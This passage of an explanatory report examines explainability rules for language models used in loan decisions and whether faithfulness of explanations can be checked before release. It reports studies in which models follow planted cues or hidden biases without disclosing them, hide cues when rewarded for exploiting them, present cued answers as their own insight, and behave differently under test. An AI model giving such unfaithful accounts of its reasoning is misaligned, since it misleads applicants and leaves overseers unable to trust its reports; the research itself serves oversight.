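# Explainability requirements for deployed language models and whether they can be verified before release

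## What counts as an explanation of a language model's output

An explainability requirement is a rule that an AI system, or the organisation that uses it, must give people reasons for what the system produces. Lawmakers, standards bodies and researchers have proposed many such rules, some requiring reasons in plain language and others requiring machine-readable data attached to each output. The rules increasingly apply to large language models, which learn to write from very large collections of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Anyone who wants to enforce such a rule before a system goes into use needs to know what an explanation is and how to tell a good one from a bad one.

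In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an assistant built on a general-purpose language model to read loan applications. One applicant earns 3,000 a month and pays 1,350 of it towards existing debts. The assistant recommends refusing the loan and gives too much debt as the reason.

Suppose an assistant recommends that a bank refuse a loan and gives as its reason that the applicant spends 45% of income on debt. This explanation makes three claims: that the applicant spends that much, which is true in this case; that the spending exceeds the limit in the bank's lending policy, which is presumably somewhere below 45%; and that the debts led the assistant to recommend refusal. A clerk can check the first claim against bank statements and the second against the policy, but nothing in the file shows whether the third is true.

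### How the assistant comes to write the sentence

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes all the text so far (the bank's instructions, the application and whatever the model has already written) and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on bank regulation, describes this choice as a random draw among the most likely tokens, so the same application can get different answers on different runs.

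The assistant produces the recommendation "refuse" and the reason for it in the same way. If the recommendation comes first, the model computes the reason from text that already includes the recommendation. The reason will therefore probably fit the recommendation, regardless of what caused the recommendation.

Older lending software was easier to explain. A programmer might have written a line that refused any applicant whose debt payments exceeded 40% of income, and anyone could explain a refusal by pointing to that line. A language model also has code, but the code only lays out the arithmetic. How the model handles an application depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's outputs. No line of code or single weight stands for debt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts this learning from data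 with hand-written instructions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that the company's Claude models learn as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

Researchers can partly trace how a language model produces an output, and the model's own account of that process can be wrong. Anthropic's researchers looked inside one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it wrote rhyming verse, and found that it settled on a rhyme word before starting the line that would end with it. They also traced how it adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from text that people wrote, and learned separately how to do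 them. Tracing the process took hours of work and captured only a fraction of the computation, even on prompts of a few dozen words, which are much shorter than a loan application.

### A good reason and the real reason

An *explanation* here is an account, meant for a person, of why a system gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. A *justification* is a set of reasons that would support the output under the relevant rules, whether or not those reasons caused it. "The debts are too high" could be either, and a reader cannot tell which from the wording alone.

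The distinction between explanation and justification is old, but people draw it in different places. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey of AI research that defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which may or may not rely on how someone reached it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which draws on legal scholarship, treats explanation as part of justification. On this view, a decision-maker names the main factors behind the decision and then shows that it was right and just. This reasonably describes what we hope a judge does, but applying it to a language model is risky because the model can show that a decision was right and just without naming the factors behind it. *Data over dialogue* (2025), on AI in medicine, finds that the technical literature rarely separates explanation from justification.

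Two further terms describe how good an explanation is. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning process or, more cautiously, what determined the output. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find the explanation. These definitions, from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), have become standard.

Suppose an assistant recommends rejecting a loan application and cites the applicant's debts, but would have recommended approval if the same figures had come with a covering letter in fluent rather than halting English. The explanation would be plausible, since it is accurate about the applicant and consistent with sound lending policy, and a loan officer would accept it without question. It would also be unfaithful, because it omits the effect of the letter's English on the recommendation.

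*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, using paired versions of each application that differed in one respect. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, treating it as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. It never cited religion as a factor.

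One flipped decision proves little, since random sampling could have caused it. The researchers therefore counted flips in each direction across the whole set. Chance flips should roughly cancel out, but the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Its written reasoning cited religion as a factor in only 12.4% of the flipped cases. Proficient English raised approvals by 2 to 5 points in three of the seven models, and the models' reasoning mostly omitted this factor too.

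The experiment shows that a model's decision can change while its stated reason stays the same. It does not show discrimination, as Arcuschin and colleagues note. They use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, and some of the factors that go unmentioned may be legitimate.

An explanation can also be faithful but give a bad reason. This would be the case if the assistant wrote that it recommends refusal because the letter is badly spelled, and correcting the spelling did change the recommendation to approval. Or the assistant might misread 1,350 as 13,500 and faithfully report that the debts exceed the applicant's income. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model can get an answer wrong and still explain faithfully how it got there. This is much better for the applicant than a plausible but unfaithful explanation,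 because it shows exactly what to contest. The unfaithful explanation would have the applicant pay down debts that made no difference to the recommendation. Jacovi and Goldberg, whose example is a judge reading a prediction of reoffending, think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

### One refusal and the general pattern

An explanation can concern a single output or a system's behaviour in general. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call these local and global explainability, and observe that customers mostly want the local kind while developers, validators and regulators care more about the global. The two are easy to confuse. The 3.7-point gap describes Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour over thousands of applications, and does not show that religion decided any particular case. Similarly, even if the bank's assistant usually gives most weight to debt, debt may not be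 the reason this application failed.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models, such as a short decision tree or a scorecard that adds up points, are simple enough to read. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, contrasts these with a black box that a second, simpler model approximates afterwards. *Post-hoc* methods produce an explanation after the output, for a model that nobody designed to be understandable. *Data over dialogue* objects that such methods only approximate the model's computations, which leaves it unclear how far to trust them.

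A large language model cannot be read the way a scorecard can, so the bank must rely mostly on post-hoc methods to explain its assistant's outputs. The simplest is to ask the model. Its answer, called a *self-explanation*, is another output that needs explaining. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, warns that an answer in natural language does not amount to an explanation of the reasoning behind it. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable", or readable by design, also needs testing. They note that researchers once took "attention", the part of a language model that weighs some words more heavily than others, to be a built-in explanation, and that later work cast doubt on this.

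### What the requirement attaches to

Even a perfect explanation of the assistant's sentence might not tell the applicant why the bank said no, because the assistant only makes a recommendation and the language model is only one part of the assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Different organisations may be responsible for the model and the system. The *provider* supplies the AI system, and the *deployer*, here the bank, uses it in its own work.

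| Object of the requirement | In the loan case | What an explanation would cover |
|---|---|---|
| The output | The recommendation to refuse | What in this application led to it |
| The model | The general language model underneath | How it was trained and how it tends to behave |
| The whole product | The model plus the bank's instructions, policy documents and calculations | How the parts turn an application into a recommendation |
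| The decision | The bank's refusal | Who decided, on what grounds, and how much the recommendation counted |

Faults can occur at any of these levels. If the product's document search gives the model last year's lending policy, the applicant will be wronged even if the model's explanation of its output is completely faithful.

If a requirement does not specify what must be explained, people can meet it by explaining whatever is easiest. *AI Explainability Explained* (Debevoise Data Blog, 2025), from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, distinguishes five kinds of explainability: of the process, the design, the data, the model and the rationale. A bank could document its process fully, including who signed off on what, without anyone knowing why the model wrote "refuse". Citing the International Organization for Standardization's technical specification on explainability (ISO, 2025) would not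 resolve the ambiguity, because it covers the behaviours, outputs and results of both models and systems.

The same blog post argues that people expect too much of explanations. A loan officer cannot say exactly how much each factor counted either, and a refused mortgage applicant needs to know only the main factors in the decision. I think most readers would accept both points.

The main drivers of an output are hard to identify. According to the post, a language model's own answer about why it produced an output "almost certainly won't be accurate". But a bank can run the same application through a model a thousand times with one fact changed, which would be impractical with a loan officer. The comparison with people therefore supports asking for less detail, but not accepting whatever reason the model writes.

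### What it would take to verify an explanation before release

A model or system is *released* when it first becomes available for real use. Verifying an explainability requirement before then takes a defined property, a test for it, a pass mark, a competent checker, and grounds to expect that the result will hold in use.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find no agreed definition of explainability, despite the confident wording of many rules. They use the word for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how, and they note that NIST, the US standards agency, has used the two words the other way round. An earlier report, NIST (2021), is more helpful. It lists four principles: a system should give a reason for its output, the user should be able to understand the reason, the reason should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only within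 the limits of its design and with sufficient confidence. The bank's assistant meets the first principle whenever it writes a sentence about debts, but checking whether that sentence reflects how the assistant produced its output requires a separate test.

Human ratings cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such ratings measure plausibility, since anyone who could judge an explanation's faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do their jobs without being faithful. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this tool, but its highlights would reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. Researchers therefore have to rely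 on indirect measures, such as whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that these measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

A *threshold*, or pass mark, is the stated level a system must reach on a stated measure. Requiring perfection would be unreasonable, because an explanation short enough to read leaves things out, and a determined critic will always find some input on which it misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask instead whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or type of input. That is sensible, but someone still has to choose the threshold. In their own study, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a factor as unmentioned if the model cited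 it in no more than 30% of flipped decisions, and they checked that their results were not very sensitive to this choice. A regulator who adopted the same figure would also have to defend letting a lender's assistant omit a decisive factor from its explanations in some share of cases.

The checker needs skill, independence and access, all of which are scarce in banking. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they use, because it came from third parties. Providers may decline to explain proprietary models to outside validators. The paper adds that supervisors will have to invest in training their own staff.

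An explanation that passes a test before release may not hold up afterward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict performance or risk in real use. It also reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so an assistant might explain itself more carefully to an examiner than to a loan officer. In addition, when a provider tests its model before release, the bank has not yet written its instructions, loaded its lending policy or received any applications.

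## What the law requires to be explained, by whom and when

A refused loan applicant can already demand reasons under several laws, most of which bind the bank rather than the company that trained the model. The oldest of these in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, and to information about the likely consequences.

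Lawyers disagreed for years about how much the regulation required companies to explain. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) writes that some scholars saw only a limited right to some information, while others saw a full right to an explanation, a word that appears in the regulation's preamble but not in its articles. An appeal court in Amsterdam held that companies only have to disclose how much weight each factor carries across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's highest court, thought people should get both the general weights and the reasons for their own result.

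### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells automated credit assessments, had rated the customer's credit standing as too low. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it had given the customer neither meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor a sufficient reason for being unable to do so. A second court, responsible for enforcing that ruling, could not tell what the company had to do, so it referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

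According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment, a company that assesses credit automatically must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, and how, well enough to challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

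For a language model, the important word in the judgment is "actually". If the assistant recommended refusal because of the covering letter's halting English, and the bank tells the applicant only about the debts, the bank has described a procedure that the assistant did not follow. The judgment therefore requires something close to faithfulness, though the Court set no test for it.

The Court did suggest that it might be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which a bank could test. For example, the bank might tell the applicant that the assistant would have recommended approval if debt payments had been 1,000 a month instead of 1,350. The bank can check this by rerunning the application several times with the lower figure. But the Court did not order banks to provide this information, and a true counterfactual can still mislead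 by omission. The bank could report the effect of the debts accurately without ever testing whether a different letter would have changed the result.

Companies often respond to such requests by claiming trade secrets. Under the judgment, the company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests. National law may not make it a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. This procedure addresses companies that withhold information they have, but a bank that rents a language model may not have the information at all. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's main AI law, describes this difficulty as common.

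It is also unclear whether the GDPR covers the bank's assistant, because the strongest version of the right concerns decisions that a machine makes alone, and here a loan officer signs the refusal. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court held that a credit score from an outside agency already counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the rule would probably apply to the bank if the officer accepts whatever the assistant recommends, but probably not if the officer studies each file and often disagrees. The applicant's right may then depend on the officer's working habits, which the applicant cannot observe.

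### Credit law and the AI Act's own right to an explanation

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied through member states' laws since 20 November 2026, mostly avoids that difficulty. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that merely involves automated processing of personal data, a condition that Górski notes is much easier to meet. The applicant can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision.

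This is the most directly useful right the applicant has, but its content is still vague. Górski lists what "logic" might mean: a bare notice that the lender used AI, where the system fits into the lender's procedure, what data it received, how each factor influences decisions in general or influenced this one, or the full set of formulas. A lender will be tempted to choose the cheapest of these. Górski would prefer a justification in legal and social terms to a technical account.

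The AI Act provides its own right to an explanation. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including credit scoring and recruitment, and the Act treats systems for these uses as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 86*, the official text with the 2026 amendments, covers decisions that a deployer bases on such a system's output. A person affected by the decision can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

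A bank might comply by writing that its assistant read the application and recommended refusal, and that an officer agreed because debt payments take up 45% of income. Neither statement explains why the assistant recommended refusal, and both could be true even if it did so because of something in the covering letter.

In credit cases the bank may not owe even this. Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, since the Consumer Credit Directive already gives borrowers an explanation. The European consumer organisation BEUC reads the clause the same way for data protection, accepting in a footnote in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right does.

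Górski's conclusion may go slightly too far, because the words "to the extent" remove only the overlap between the laws. A mortgage, for example, falls outside the Consumer Credit Directive, and if a loan officer really makes the decision, the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions may not apply either. Article 86 would then be the applicant's best remaining claim.

BEUC wants the EU to issue guidelines on these requirements. It asks that deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and that a deployer who thinks it owes no explanation say why within a short deadline. It also argues that an explanation should let consumers spot breaches of the Act, such as missing human oversight, so that they can complain to a market surveillance authority. The text of Article 86 does not plainly require that much, but the Dun & Bradstreet judgment gives the argument some support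 because it tied the content of an explanation to the ability to challenge a decision.

### What the provider must prepare before release

The AI Act's duties before release fall mainly on the provider and are not meant to inform the applicant. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation that lets authorities and outside assessors judge whether the system complies with the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to let smaller companies supply this documentation on a simplified form.

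Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and to supply clear and correct instructions. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, the aai-institute's engineering guide to the article, identifies the items in those instructions that relate to explanation. They include any technical capability of the system to provide information that helps explain its output, and information that helps the deployer interpret that output. Both are required only "where applicable", so a provider whose assistant cannot reliably explain its output may have little to write under the first.

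Article 14 concerns the people who supervise the system, such as the loan officer. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls for a system that enables them to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. Under *Recital 73*, a passage from the Act's preamble also reproduced by the firm, the provider should identify suitable oversight measures before the system goes on the market.

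A person can interpret an output correctly without knowing what caused it. Suppose a loan officer learns from the instructions that the assistant often misreads the income of self-employed applicants. Treating its recommendations to refuse such applicants with caution is sensible oversight, but the officer may still not know why it recommended refusing a particular one.

A bank that builds its own assistant on another company's general-purpose system can become the provider, with all the duties above, if it puts that system to a high-risk use. The original supplier must then cooperate. Under the 2026 amendments, it must share enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. Member states can fine suppliers that do not. The supplier is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system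 into a high-risk one. The bank would still have some help, because a separate provision requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it to have a written agreement on information and technical access.

Some of the Act's transparency rules don't require providers to give reasons for a system's output. According to the European Commission, since 2 August 2026 providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and to add machine-readable marks to generated content. Such a mark identifies the assistant's letter as machine-made but doesn't explain why the letter recommends refusal.

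### The postponed dates

None of the duties in Articles 11, 13 and 14 applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Council of the European Union (2026) explains in the preamble that the technical standards and the national authorities that should enforce the rules were late.

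Article 86 is harder to date. Legislators did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without their own date still apply from 2 August 2026. Before the amendment, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gave the same date for Article 86. On this view, the right is already in force.

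But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, these provisions would leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to before December 2027, since every credit assistant in use today was on the market earlier, though a court might read them differently. Article 111(2) could also keep an assistant released in November 2027 outside these rules for years if its design hardly changed.

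### The United States, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. A lender may not simply cite its internal policy or a low score.

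The official commentary on Regulation B comes closer to a faithfulness requirement than anything in the AI Act. The stated reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If a scoring system counted the age of the applicant's car against them, the lender must give that as the reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A notice that gave the debts as the reason when the letter's English had decided the matter would not meet this standard. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

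The regulation makes no exception for models that are hard to understand. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for it, said in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if the lender then cannot give specific and accurate reasons.

Some states require explanations for more than credit decisions. Minnesota's consumer privacy law, in force since July 2025, covers profiling used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those about housing or employment. People can question the result, learn the reason for it and, where feasible, learn what they could have done to get a different decision. The EU's judges suggested providing similar counterfactual information, but Minnesota's statute requires it. The law exempts banks, so it would not help the loan applicant. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will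 require many businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about people to tell them beforehand how it works and, on request, to explain its logic and the outcome. These regulations also exclude much of the financial data that federal law already covers.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, treats loan screening as a "high-impact" use of AI. Businesses that offer high-impact AI, or products and services built on it, must draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data. They must do so only as far as is technically feasible. This limit is realistic for language models, but it also means that businesses have to explain less about systems that are poorly understood. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

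In the United Kingdom the main guidance is *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, which the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2020. It describes six kinds of explanation, which cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data used, and what the organisation did on fairness, on safety and performance, and on the effects on people. It advises organisations to choose which kinds to give before they build or buy a system, so that the system can supply them. The guidance sets out good practice, but the binding rules are in the UK's version of the GDPR, which Parliament amended in 2025. Under these rules, an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means must give that person information about the decision and let them contest it.

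### Rules for the models underneath

The laws discussed so far apply to specific uses of AI, such as lending. Newer rules apply to general-purpose models regardless of use, and it matters whether these rules require explanations of outputs or only documentation about the model.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give information to companies that build on their models. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, includes a standard form covering details such as the model's architecture, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Under the code, providers of the most capable models also commit to assessing and reducing severe risks and reporting on this to the EU's AI Office. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation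 timeline last updated in October 2026, following the code does not bring the legal presumption of compliance that a formal standard would.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is similar. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A developer could comply with both the code and SB 53 without its model explaining any of its outputs. This gap is defensible because the developer does not know that a bank will use its model to screen loans. But as a result, nobody has checked the model's explanations when the bank starts building on it.

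### Who explains what, and when

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | About what | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Art. 15(1)(h) | Organisation controlling the data | Person affected | Procedure and principles actually applied | On request, normally after the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Art. 18(8) | Lender | Borrower | The creditworthiness assessment and the part automation played | On request, after the assessment |
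| AI Act, Art. 86 | Deployer | Person affected | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | After the decision |
| AI Act, Art. 11 | Provider | Authorities and assessors | Evidence that the system complies | Before release |
| AI Act, Art. 13 | Provider | Deployer | How to interpret and use the output | Before release |
| AI Act, Art. 14 | Provider, then deployer | Human overseers | Limits of the system and meaning of its output | Before release and in use |
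| US Regulation B | Lender | Credit applicant | Specific principal reasons | After the refusal |
| Minnesota privacy law | Organisation controlling the data | Consumer | Reason for the result and, if feasible, how to change it | After the decision |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Business offering high-impact AI | Users and people affected | Result, main criteria and outline of training data | Plan in place when offering the system, explanation in use |
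| UK GDPR | Organisation controlling the data | Person affected | The automated decision | After the decision |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Model provider | Authorities and companies building on the model | The model | From release onwards |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of frontier models | Public and state authorities | The model and catastrophic risks | Mostly at or before release |

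Most duties to explain a particular decision therefore fall on the organisation that made it, and apply only afterwards. Duties that apply before release mostly require documents and instructions for regulators and deployers. South Korea is the clearest exception, because it requires businesses to prepare a plan in advance for explaining results.

The two sets of duties are less separate in practice than in the table. A lender has only 30 days to give the true reasons for a refusal, so if it takes Regulation B seriously, it has to establish before using the assistant that it can produce accurate reasons. A duty owed after the decision thus becomes a condition of use. The same applies to a European bank that must describe the procedure "actually applied". However, no regulator has to approve the method first, and an applicant who receives a plausible but false reason has little cause to complain.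 A bank could therefore break these rules for years without the bank or anyone else noticing.

None of the laws sets a numerical level of faithfulness for explanations. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare their systems' accuracy and the metrics used, but it has no equivalent requirement for explanations. The American commentary advises lenders that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, but that figure doesn't measure faithfulness.

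## Explanations the model writes about itself

The cheapest way for a bank to meet these duties is to have the assistant write the reasons itself. The bank can ask the assistant for a reason after it makes a recommendation, use the reasoning trace (the text that many models now write while working towards an answer), or use the summary that many products show in place of the trace. All three kinds of self-explanation might cite debt payments of 45% of income, but each may relate differently to what caused the recommendation.

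A reason written after the recommendation cannot have caused it, though the two may share a cause. The same weights process the same application both times, and the model can reuse values it computed when it first read the application. If the covering letter's halting English pushed the recommendation towards refusal, it might also push the model towards mentioning the letter, but nothing ensures this. Asking for a reason can also change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to evidence that models' predictions can become either more or less accurate when the prompt asks for an explanation. A bank that tests its assistant with explanations switched on should therefore be wary of switching them off later.

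A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer and computes the answer from text that includes the trace, so the trace can be part of the cause. Researchers check this by tampering with traces. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the trace, the trace probably had little influence on it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that the effect varied substantially from task to task.

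Even when a trace determines the answer, it can omit a factor that influenced the decision. An applicant's halting English might lead the model to write more harshly about their debts, and the harsh passage might then lead to a refusal. Arcuschin and colleagues make this general point, and in their loan experiment a sentence about religion changed decisions while the reasoning discussed debt.

A summary of the reasoning trace is a step further removed from the model's actual reasoning than the trace itself. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) says that the summary is short, is usually written by a cheaper and less capable model, and can miss the substance of the reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention the letter, a bank that sees only the summary cannot tell whether the trace mentioned it.

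### Planting a cause

In an ordinary loan file, nobody knows the true cause of a recommendation, so nobody can check the explanation against it. Researchers solve this by introducing a known cause. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue in the prompt that points to one option, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to that option, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the cue.

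Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt contained example questions in which the first option was always correct. The models then favoured the first option on new questions too, but their written reasoning gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the method with six kinds of cue on two models trained to reason at length before answering. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long trace is not evidence of faithfulness. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the traces slightly more faithful at first, but the improvement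 then stopped. When training instead led models to exploit a cue for reward, their traces mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended little on model size but heavily on the kind of cue.

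| What the prompt told the model | Traces that acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's metadata gives this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

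Models disclosed cues that suggested rule-breaking most often and social pressure least often. The English in a covering letter is very different from a stolen answer key, so the higher disclosure rates are a poor guide to the loan case.

These numbers do not establish that faithfulness improved sharply after 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the first study and 74.8% in the second, but Young suggests that the later cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the later test used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge alone can also change the result substantially. A single AI judge produced the 69.7% figure. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three other AI judges, gave 82.6% on the same 10,276 cases. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two procedures gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

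Applicants normally read the final answer rather than the trace. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the traces in Young's study mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. But the prompt asked the model to select one option, so the answers may also have been too short to include reasons. In either case, a bank that passes on only the answer may discard the more informative text.

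### When the model has to show its working

Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that a model can follow a simple cue without mentioning it. But if the cue is a calculation too hard for a single pass through the network, they argued, the model has to write out the working, and a reader can then see what it is doing.

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (October 2026) tested whether models mention the cues that influence their answers. They gave eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 60 graduate-level science questions each, using only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least two of four tries. Every model followed plain cues to some extent. They measured unfaithfulness as the share of questions on which the model followed the cue without mentioning it, minus how often it chose the same option without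 the cue. This was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5.

When following the cue required a calculation, the excess fell to almost nothing for most models. Opus 4.8 still followed many of these cues but nearly always disclosed them in its traces. The experiment cannot distinguish a model that can't do the calculation from one that could do it but is less likely to use the cue when it has to write out the working.

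Dhoot and colleagues then tried other puzzles, such as long multiplication and logical deduction. Models often wrote out their use of the cue even when they could have solved the puzzle without writing out the steps. This is encouraging, but because the models didn't need to disclose the cue, training could remove the disclosure. In the open model OLMo-3, traces from an early stage of training often described working out the right answer and then choosing the cued one instead. After a later stage, the model followed cues less often, but when it did, its traces tended to contain an argument for the cued answer, presented as the model's own insight.

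None of this helps much with the loan, because the necessity argument applies best to difficult tasks and many of the influences that matter in lending are simple. Dividing 1,350 by 3,000 is easy, and a model can react to halting English without any written working. Training a model to reason at length does not seem to fix the problem either. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model from the same family on loan approvals and found the same number of unmentioned influences in both.

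Even a trace that mentions the right factor may be wrong about its effect on the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast's traces mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than those of the other models in that study, but in loan cases they described the backgrounds as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count such a remark as a mention, but only a comparison of decisions can show whether it is true.

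### Counterfactuals that the model proposes

A language model will readily write the kind of counterfactual that the EU's Court of Justice suggested, such as the level of debt payments at which it would have recommended approval. Unlike most self-explanations, this one is easy to check by rerunning the application with that level of payments.

A good counterfactual has to be *valid*, meaning that it changes the result, and *minimal*, meaning that it changes the input no more than necessary. Suppose the recommendation changes when payments fall to 1,200. If the assistant says that payments of 1,300 would have been enough, the counterfactual is invalid, and the applicant may pay off debts for nothing. A counterfactual of zero payments is valid but nearly useless, because it is far from minimal.

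Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models for both properties. The models had to predict from two to four facts whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers ran each model on every possible combination of facts, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew exactly where its predictions changed. They then asked it for a counterfactual to each prediction and tested the proposal in a fresh conversation. For valid proposals, they calculated how far the model had overshot:

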